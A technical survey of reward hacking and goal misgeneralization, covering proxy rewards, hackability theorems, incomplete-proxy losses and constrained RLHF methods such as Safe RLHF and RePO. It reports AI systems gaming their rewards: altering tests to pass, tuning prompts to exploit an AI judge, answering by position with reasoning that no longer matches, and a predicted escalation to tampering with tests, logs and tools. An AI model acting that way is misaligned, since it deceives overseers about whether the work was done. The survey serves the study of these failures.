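# Training methods that keep AI systems on the intended objective instead of a proxy

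## How training can replace an intended objective with a proxy

An AI system learns from a training signal, such as a score or a set of graded examples, that only approximates what its designers want. Training can therefore produce a system that pursues a *proxy*, a measurable or learnable stand-in that matches the *intended objective* in most training cases but not all. Researchers have proposed various training methods to keep a system pursuing the intended objective when the two differ.

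*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, and reaching it earns a numerical *reward*. Training adjusts the mouse's *policy*, the rule (here a neural network) that maps each situation to a move, to increase this reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A policy of going to the cheese earns the reward in all 100, while a policy of going to the corner earns it in those 99 and sometimes in the last one, if the cheese lies on the way. Because the rewards are so close, training only slightly favors going to the cheese.

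The hundredth maze is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which the proxy and the intended objective lead to different behavior. If the designers then release the mouse into mazes with cheese in arbitrary places, they cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Distinguishing cases were one in a hundred mazes during training, and now they are nearly all of them. In these mazes, the mouse will go to the corner without a wrong turn and miss the cheese.

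A mistake about cheese does little harm, but the same kind of mistake is worrying when it involves a *safety-critical distinction*, a difference between situations or actions that changes what is safe to do. For example, a coding model can pass a test by solving the task or by altering the test, and a score that records only whether the test passed rewards both equally.

In large language models, the problem arises mostly during *post-training*, the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training on text. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned more reward more likely. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they pick. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,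 Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing truthfulness, tone and safety into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore get the same score. How much damage such scoring errors do depends partly on *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes behavior toward a higher score. A rare, high-scoring fabrication may stay rare under light pressure but can become the usual answer under heavy pressure.

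### A right reward and a wrong one

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an AI system competently pursues a proxy in new situations, even though its training reward was correct in the situations it covered. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, an arcade game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally went past the coin without touching it.

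Either "run right" or "run to the wall" would explain this behavior, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and steers the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training run had produced one proxy in the policy, running right, and another in the critic, reaching the wall.

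The effect can also occur with features other than position. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the designers intended the goal to be color or shape, since no training case distinguished the two.

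*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was given a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, two values were unknown, and the model had to ask for them before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. The ten examples fit the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" as well as they fit the intended rule. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their cases to show the effect, so the cases establish that it happens but provide little evidence of how often.

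*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but the model could earn it by choosing A without solving the question. The model learned the position, and its written reasoning no longer matched its choices. The change also appeared on data outside the training set.

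*Reward hacking* means scoring highly by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automated procedure rewrote a model's prompt to raise its scores from another model acting as judge. The judge passed the rationales of 80.0 percent of answers, up from 23.1 percent, because the new prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at doing so did not change.

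Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behavior with the training reward. The score is high if the agent has hacked the reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and misses its 10 points. The two failures need different remedies. Correcting the reward would not have fixed the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already right. A judge that favors certain words would still do so if given more varied inputs.

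Real cases can be hard to classify this way. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "be helpful and harmless" did. But the people comparing answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the reward itself may have favored the advice. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, and the output alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

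Goal misgeneralization can also lead to reward hacking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that when training cannot distinguish between two goals, an agent may learn the wrong one, and applies this result to honesty. If the evaluator never errs during training, a model may misgeneralize by learning to predict what the evaluator would accept instead of learning to be honest. Once the evaluator starts making mistakes, the same model can hack the reward.

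### Why a network may settle on the simpler rule

Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might find a proxy that fits the data before it finds the intended rule. The proxy may depend on features that the network learns more easily, as moving right is easier to learn than finding the coin. It may also give more frequent feedback. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it could never use.

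The tendency toward simple rules, or *simplicity bias*, has a mathematical treatment in singular learning theory, which studies how a learner's preferences among solutions shift as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to argue that a simple, misaligned solution can beat a more accurate but more complex one when data are limited. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. Their idealized learner favors the region of parameter settings with the lowest value of

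$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training episodes and $G$ is the *regret*, the gap between the return a policy gets and the best return achievable. The coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. It is low when a broad range of parameter settings produces about the same performance, and high when the settings have to be precise. The cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simpler proxy therefore stays ahead of the intended rule as long as

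$$\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{proxy}} > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\bigl(G_{\text{proxy}} - G_{\text{intended}}\bigr)$$

If training includes cases that distinguish the two rules, the regret difference on the right is positive, and enough data will eventually overcome the simpler rule's advantage. Without such cases, the difference is zero, and the simpler rule keeps its advantage however long training continues.

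Elliott and colleagues tested this account on a simplified version of the cheese maze, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In their main runs, the cheese lay in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and at a random spot in the rest. The policy improved in three distinct stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then switched abruptly to heading for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest route. After a second abrupt switch, it went directly to the cheese. Across 25 trained networks, the estimated complexity averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages. Stopping training at the middle stage would have produced a policy that sought the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in more than half the episodes.

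The complexity gap between the last two stages is about 200. If the corner rule loses an average of 0.01 of return per maze, the inequality reverses at roughly 250,000 episodes. If the distinguishing mazes are ten times rarer, the loss falls to 0.001 and the inequality reverses at roughly 3 million episodes. These estimates apply only to the idealized learner. How closely ordinary gradient-based training follows it is an open problem, though the jumps in the experiment match the theory's qualitative prediction.

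### Capability, alignment and the choice of data

Simplicity bias is also a large part of why networks can handle new inputs, because the simple rule behind the data is often the true one. Some alignment researchers argue that this mainly helps capability. General skill raises the score on almost any task, including tasks whose designers got details wrong, while a particular goal is reinforced only by feedback that bears on it. Every maze trains the mouse to avoid walls, since running into them keeps it from reaching either the cheese or the corner, but only the rare maze trains it to choose the cheese over the corner.

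The argument also applies after training ends. A model with a bad habit in arithmetic will eventually write a program that crashes, and a capable model can trace the fault and work around it. A model that values approval above honesty gets no similar failure to expose the problem. If it reviews its values at all, it judges them by those same values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss this concern using Soares's phrase "capabilities generalize further than alignment". They treat it as a possibility because knowledge of which internal structures survive a distribution shift is still limited.

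All this describes what happens by default, but designers choose the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that including a small share of levels with randomly placed coins helped a great deal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most current alignment methods already work by shaping the training distribution. They want to turn this into a discipline they call patterning, in which engineers know what structure a given pattern in the data will produce in the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the initial training text also affected a model's alignment, and that post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

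Other proposals widen what training covers. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) would replace the single proxy with a family of proxies, each with its own data, loss function and acceptable error. It would keep some of them out of training to test whether good behavior carries over to requirements the model never trained on. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding decisions such as whether to evade human control to the training set, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

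The reply is sound, as the inequality above shows, but it requires someone to find the distinguishing cases before the system encounters them in use. Shah and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty, because many features of the world never vary during training. Their example is a scheduling assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants. The reward also has to be correct in the rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, and do not solve the problem of making it so.

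### Where a distinction can drop out

Missing cases are only one way to lose a distinction.

- **The score** can give the same number to two outcomes that differ in safety.
- **The training cases** can include too few situations, or none, in which the proxy and the intended objective disagree.
- **The internal representation** can merge a safe and a dangerous situation, so that later parts of the network cannot respond to the difference.
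- **Mixed examples** can teach an unwanted trait along with a wanted skill, and the trait can then spread to unrelated situations.
- **Later training** can erase a distinction that the model had already learned.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses the last two alongside goal misgeneralization. It cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behavior, and work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example behaves harmfully more broadly.

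"Collapse into a proxy" fairly describes all five, but it is not a single established technical quantity. Even within reward hacking, Wahi separates the largest possible gap between proxy score and true score, the gap that optimization actually reaches, and the largest fall in true performance along the way. These quantities can differ. For example, a score that is always five points too high has a constant gap but does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly. Compression alone also does not prove that hacking must follow, since a single number can preserve all the ordering a task needs.

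*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' division of wrong rewards into three types. Misweighted rewards include the right considerations in the wrong proportions, ontological errors replace the intended concept with a different measure, and scope errors apply the right measure over too narrow a domain.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization also vary. Langosco and colleagues require that a goal explain the agent's behavior better than a goalless rule would, and that the agent earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define "low". Shah and colleagues add that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Usage is even looser. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, and the paper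 on the option-A experiment has "reward hacking" in its title but classes the result as goal misgeneralization in its text.

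## When a simplified reward is safe to optimize

A reward that people write down or learn from data almost always leaves out part of the intended objective. The omission does no harm if raising the simplified reward never lowers the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this holds. They compare policies by *expected return*, the average total reward a policy collects, written $J$. A proxy reward is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

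$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable* over that set.

The definition does not depend on the path that training takes. Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds on any path, because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and sometimes jumps to very different ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the definition to language models, treating a model as a policy that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses.

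Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the two rooms are worth more.

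Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives the attic and bedroom together a score of 2 and the kitchen a score of 1, even though the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 in total.

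### Merging outcomes without reversing them

The equal reward for rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2 is a *simplification*. It ties some policies that the true reward ranks, but it never reverses a ranking. The formal definition also requires that policies with equal true value stay tied. A simplification can still fail once policies may act at random, even though it looks like an ideal proxy.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
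|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| 80% A, 20% C | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Among A, B and C alone, the proxy gives A and B the same score and doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The last row adds a policy that follows A 80 percent of the time and C the rest. B scores higher than this mixture on the proxy, 1 against 0.8, but the mixture has a higher true reward, 2.4 against 2. Switching from the mixture to B is therefore reward hacking.

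The same happens with any mixture of A and C that is more than two-thirds A but not pure A. A mixture with two-thirds A matches B's true value, but only pure A matches B's proxy value. Because the proxy gives A and B the same value, it no longer reflects how much risk A's advantage over B justifies.

Mixing A and B causes no problem, because every mixture has a proxy value of 1 and a true value between 2 and 3, which keeps it above C on both measures. If these were the only mixtures available, the proxy would still be a simplification even though the set of policies would be infinite.

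### The general theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that the failure in the table is the general case. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The reward for a step depends only on that step, not on earlier history. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only in two cases:

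- The proxy or the true reward is constant over the set, so that it makes no distinctions between policies.
- The proxy ranks every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does.

A useful simplification is therefore impossible on such a set. The theorem holds regardless of how the environment responds to actions. It applies even if training produces only good policies, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return contains an open set. The set of policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic also contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too.

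In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that rewarded only the attic and bedroom was unhackable when the robot made fixed choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy does each thing:

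$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the visit frequency $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ does so, with later steps counting less. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and its return is the sum of those coordinates weighted by the rewards. Policies with the same true return lie on a flat surface, as do policies with the same proxy return.

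Each policy lies on two surfaces, one joining policies with the same proxy return and the other joining policies with the same true return. If the surfaces tilt differently, they divide the space around the policy into four wedges, and in one wedge the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. An open set contains policies in every direction, including that wedge, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy can be unhackable only if the two surfaces coincide. Surfaces for other return levels are parallel to these, so they coincide as well. The two rewards then rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite order, and the opposite order is clearly hackable. Merging A and B always tilts the proxy's surface, because it puts policies with different true returns on the same proxy surface.

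The argument covers policies that choose afresh at each step. A mixture like the one in the table instead picks a policy once at the start, but some step-by-step policy has the same visit frequencies. For example, an agent in the middle of a hallway could toss one coin to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", then follow that policy to an end. Tossing a coin at every step would make it wander. But it can match the visit frequencies of the single toss by choosing a direction at random in the middle and then moving away from the middle at every later step. A matching policy exists in general because the achievable visit frequencies form a convex set, a fact that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses in one of its proofs.

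That paper also proves the theorem a second way, which is closer to how training works. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, a hack exists. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set, the two returns must rank all the policies alike. This version does not assume linearity in the reward, so it also covers an agent that plans with a slightly wrong model of its environment.

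### What finite sets and looser definitions allow

With finitely many policies, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative eventually reverses every comparison between policies, but each comparison must become a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first such tie gives a proxy that differs from the true reward but contradicts none of its rankings. The result applies to the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite in the theorem's finite environments.

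*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement of this result, which is that the visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. A set of only two policies always violates this condition, and a proxy can then only agree with the true reward, reverse it or tie the two policies. Linearity also limits which rankings are possible in larger sets. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies, and a reward that ties three of them must also tie the fourth.

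Knowing that a safe proxy exists does little to help designers who cannot tell whether theirs is safe. Language models also normally sample their words at random, so results for deterministic policies do not describe them well. Guarantees over very small sets of policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy. Moving from the first to the second therefore cannot raise the proxy return while lowering the true one, but the result does not cover the policies in between.

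Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a simplified reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another could ever raise that reward while lowering the true one, even if the loss is tiny or training would never reach those policies. They note that a dishwashing robot's reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to stumble on a way to do that. They suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. Whether training will actually exploit a hackable reward is an empirical question.

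*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations a reference policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy. In the table, if the reference policy is an even mixture of A and C, it is worth 1.5. Optimizing the proxy leads to A, B or a mixture of them, all of which are improvements, so no hacking occurs. Hacking does occur if the reference policy is the 80 percent mixture and training ends at B.

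### When a proxy omits part of what matters

In the table, hacking loses at most one point, but a small error in other proxies can lose nearly everything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can reach a terminal goal through an instrumental one. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even $M/20$ for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever.

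*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy that omits some features eventually causes large losses. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

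If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only the first two. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. Setting each attribute to 5 raises the proxy from 6 to 10 and utility to 20, the maximum. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility falls to about 14.1.

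Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, *compactness*, to guarantee arbitrarily large losses. For any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements can produce this. Given compactness, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. The result is narrower than the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which covers any finite environment but shows only that a loss is possible.

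In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of this model, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth considers two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is 2 units of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not explain why only the first goes wrong. The loss would be larger if beauty could fall below zero.

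Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth rescales utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better. The proxy still leads to the same bad state, even though compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal balance* holds when every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy does not reach a best state. *Actual balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they started. In the example, actual balance holds when each feature starts at 3 and fails when each starts at 2.

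This is an improvement because designers can reason about actual balance by asking whether there is anything unmeasured whose complete loss no measured gain could make up for. For a coding model rewarded only for passing tests, one plausible example is leaving the tests intact. But both conditions cover only the end of optimization, not how soon the damage begins. They also assume that the system has enough control over the world to drive the omitted features to their minimum.

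Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the losses depend on keeping the same proxy. If the robot holds all omitted attributes constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. If people keep replacing the proxy with one that tracks the attributes that currently matter most, each short stretch of optimization can also increase true utility, provided the robot does not waste resources. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring or controlling the features that the proxy left out because they were hard to measure. Stopping when true utility starts to fall requires less measurement and control, but people still have to detect the fall.

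### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

These theorems show that harmful improvements exist, or that complete optimization reaches a bad state, but not that ordinary training of a language model will find such improvements. Wang and colleagues propose that training tends to find them. Their *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* (April 2026) attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces.

*Objective compression is* the loss of distinctions when a simple score, such as a reward model's single number, replaces a complex objective. An AI judge adds its own biases. An automatic checker for mathematics or code may verify the final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

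*Optimization amplification* occurs when optimization pressure makes behavior that exploits the evaluator's blind spots more common, partly because exploiting them is often easier than doing the task. The third force, *co-adaptation*, occurs when the evaluator and the policy change in response to each other. Repeated rounds of this can leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

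The hypothesis predicts that hacking will get worse as models become more capable and optimization stronger. Wang and colleagues expect it to move through four levels:

- **Features:** the model exaggerates surface traits that tend to score well, such as length or flattery.
- **Representations:** it takes shortcuts that the score cannot distinguish from real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning.
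- **Evaluators:** it exploits the biases of the particular judge that scores it.
- **Environments:** it alters the tests, logs or tools through which people check its work.

They also predict that a model that learns to take shortcuts on one task will take them on others, because it learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator when that is easier than doing the task.

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed reward. But a theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports Wahi's September 2026 qualification that a compressed score can still preserve the ordering a task needs. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true return, which is itself a single number, is unhackable however much detail it discards.

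A proxy must also rank randomized policies correctly, and ranking individual outcomes correctly does not guarantee this. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and a proxy gives them 3, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly, but it misranks a policy that produces A or C with equal probability. That policy has an expected value of 1.5 under both measures, which is above B's proxy value of 1 but below its true value of 2. A proxy for expected return must therefore also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. For a system that only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the proxy only needs to put them in the right order.

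Wahi also shows that the effect of amplification depends on where the scoring errors lie, and that errors on common outputs can do damage immediately. The example is an exact calculation with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 at the start. The system draws several candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, true reward follows the familiar pattern as the number of candidates grows, rising to about 0.68 and then falling toward 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, true reward falls from the start.

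Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore provides only limited protection. Wahi measures the distance by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the proxy's errors span a range of width $M$, then moving a distance $d$ changes the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

If the proxy's errors span a range of 1 and the policy moves a distance of 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.1. This is only an upper limit, and a smaller move can do more harm than a larger one. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy at a distance of 0.013 has a gap of 0.4, while one at 0.280 has a gap below a third. The second policy's gap is smaller because it moves away from the output that the proxy overrates.

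Wahi distinguishes co-adaptation, in which the model and the evaluator both change, from cases in which a model adapts to a fixed evaluator. A model that learns to exploit a fixed evaluator is evidence of amplification but not of co-adaptation. Testing for co-adaptation requires following both the model and the evaluator through several rounds of repair.

The claim about compression is easier to test. If the distinctions lost in compression are a main cause of reward hacking, a score that preserves more of the task's requirements should be harder to exploit under the same optimization pressure. Reward models that score requirements separately are one way to test this.

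## Reward models that score requirements separately

If reward hacking happens because a reward model loses the distinctions between requirements, designers can try to score each requirement separately. For example, they can use one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, or score an answer's quality separately from its length.

### How comparisons become one number

Training usually fits a reward model's score $R$ to annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

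$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\bigl(R(A)-R(B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When a reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than another, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time. With a gap of 2 points, it predicts 88 percent. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, the annotator has to weigh helpfulness against safety and give a single verdict, and the reward model learns only from that verdict.

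Suppose a harm score above 0 means that a response is harmful. Response A scores 10 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, while response B scores 6 and −1. If responses are ranked by helpfulness minus half the harm score, A gets 8.5 and B gets 6.5, so the harmful response ranks first. If the harm score must instead be at most 0, A is excluded and B is chosen.

Any weight above 1 on the cost would also rank B above A. But if A's helpfulness were 20, the weight would have to exceed 3.5, so no fixed weight rules out harm if helpfulness can rise far enough. Very large weights cause the opposite problem. With a weight of 10, a nearly useless response with helpfulness 1 and cost −2 scores higher than a good one with helpfulness 9 and cost −1, although both are harmless. A weighted sum is still a single reward, so the hackability theorem applies to it.

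### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Annotators first labeled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violation. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. With the questions separated, annotators agreed with each other 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

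The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings train a *cost model*, but rankings alone cannot show where harm begins, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the gaps unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the cost model's training loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr)$$

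Here $y_1$ is the more harmful of the two answers, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term ranks the two answers by harm. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so zero can serve as the limit between them.

Ideally, training would maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

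$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

The safety margin $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or less.

To enforce the limit, training alternates between two steps. The first updates the language model to increase $R-\lambda C$. The second updates the weight $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, according to how far the average cost is from its limit:

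$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\bigr)$$

In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.01, so an average cost of 3 would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.03 in one update, and an average of −3 would lower it to about 0.97. The language model still learns from a weighted sum at each step, but the weight keeps rising while the average cost is too high. In the example above, a model that always gave response A would raise $\lambda$ until it passed 1, where B becomes the better choice.

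Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added newly labeled data, and the later rounds included prompts from people deliberately trying to elicit harmful responses.

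A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the effect of the constraint better. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

The cost model is itself a proxy. It distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 85 to 96 percent accuracy across the three rounds. As with penalties from any imperfect monitor, training against it can favor the harm it misses. The study covered only single-turn conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that process images as well as text.

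### What an average limit allows

If 99 responses each have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of +9, the average is −0.009, which satisfies the limit even though one response is very harmful.

Training can push a model toward such combinations. If a model can choose only between responses A and B above, the most helpful policy with an average cost of zero gives A a quarter of the time. The harmless responses exactly offset the harmful ones, and average helpfulness rises from 6 to 7. A safety margin reduces the share of A, but harmless responses can still offset harmful ones whenever some responses have costs well below the limit.

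*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that a harmless response contributes zero instead of offsetting harmful ones. The hundred responses then average +0.09, which counts as a violation. RePO raises its penalty weight while violations continue, up to a cap, and never lowers it. It trains responses within the limit only for helpfulness.

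Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models. The cost model that guided training also produced the first two columns of results below, so the GPT-4 column is a more independent check, though it covers a partly different set of prompts.

| Model and method | Average cost | Responses within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
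| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

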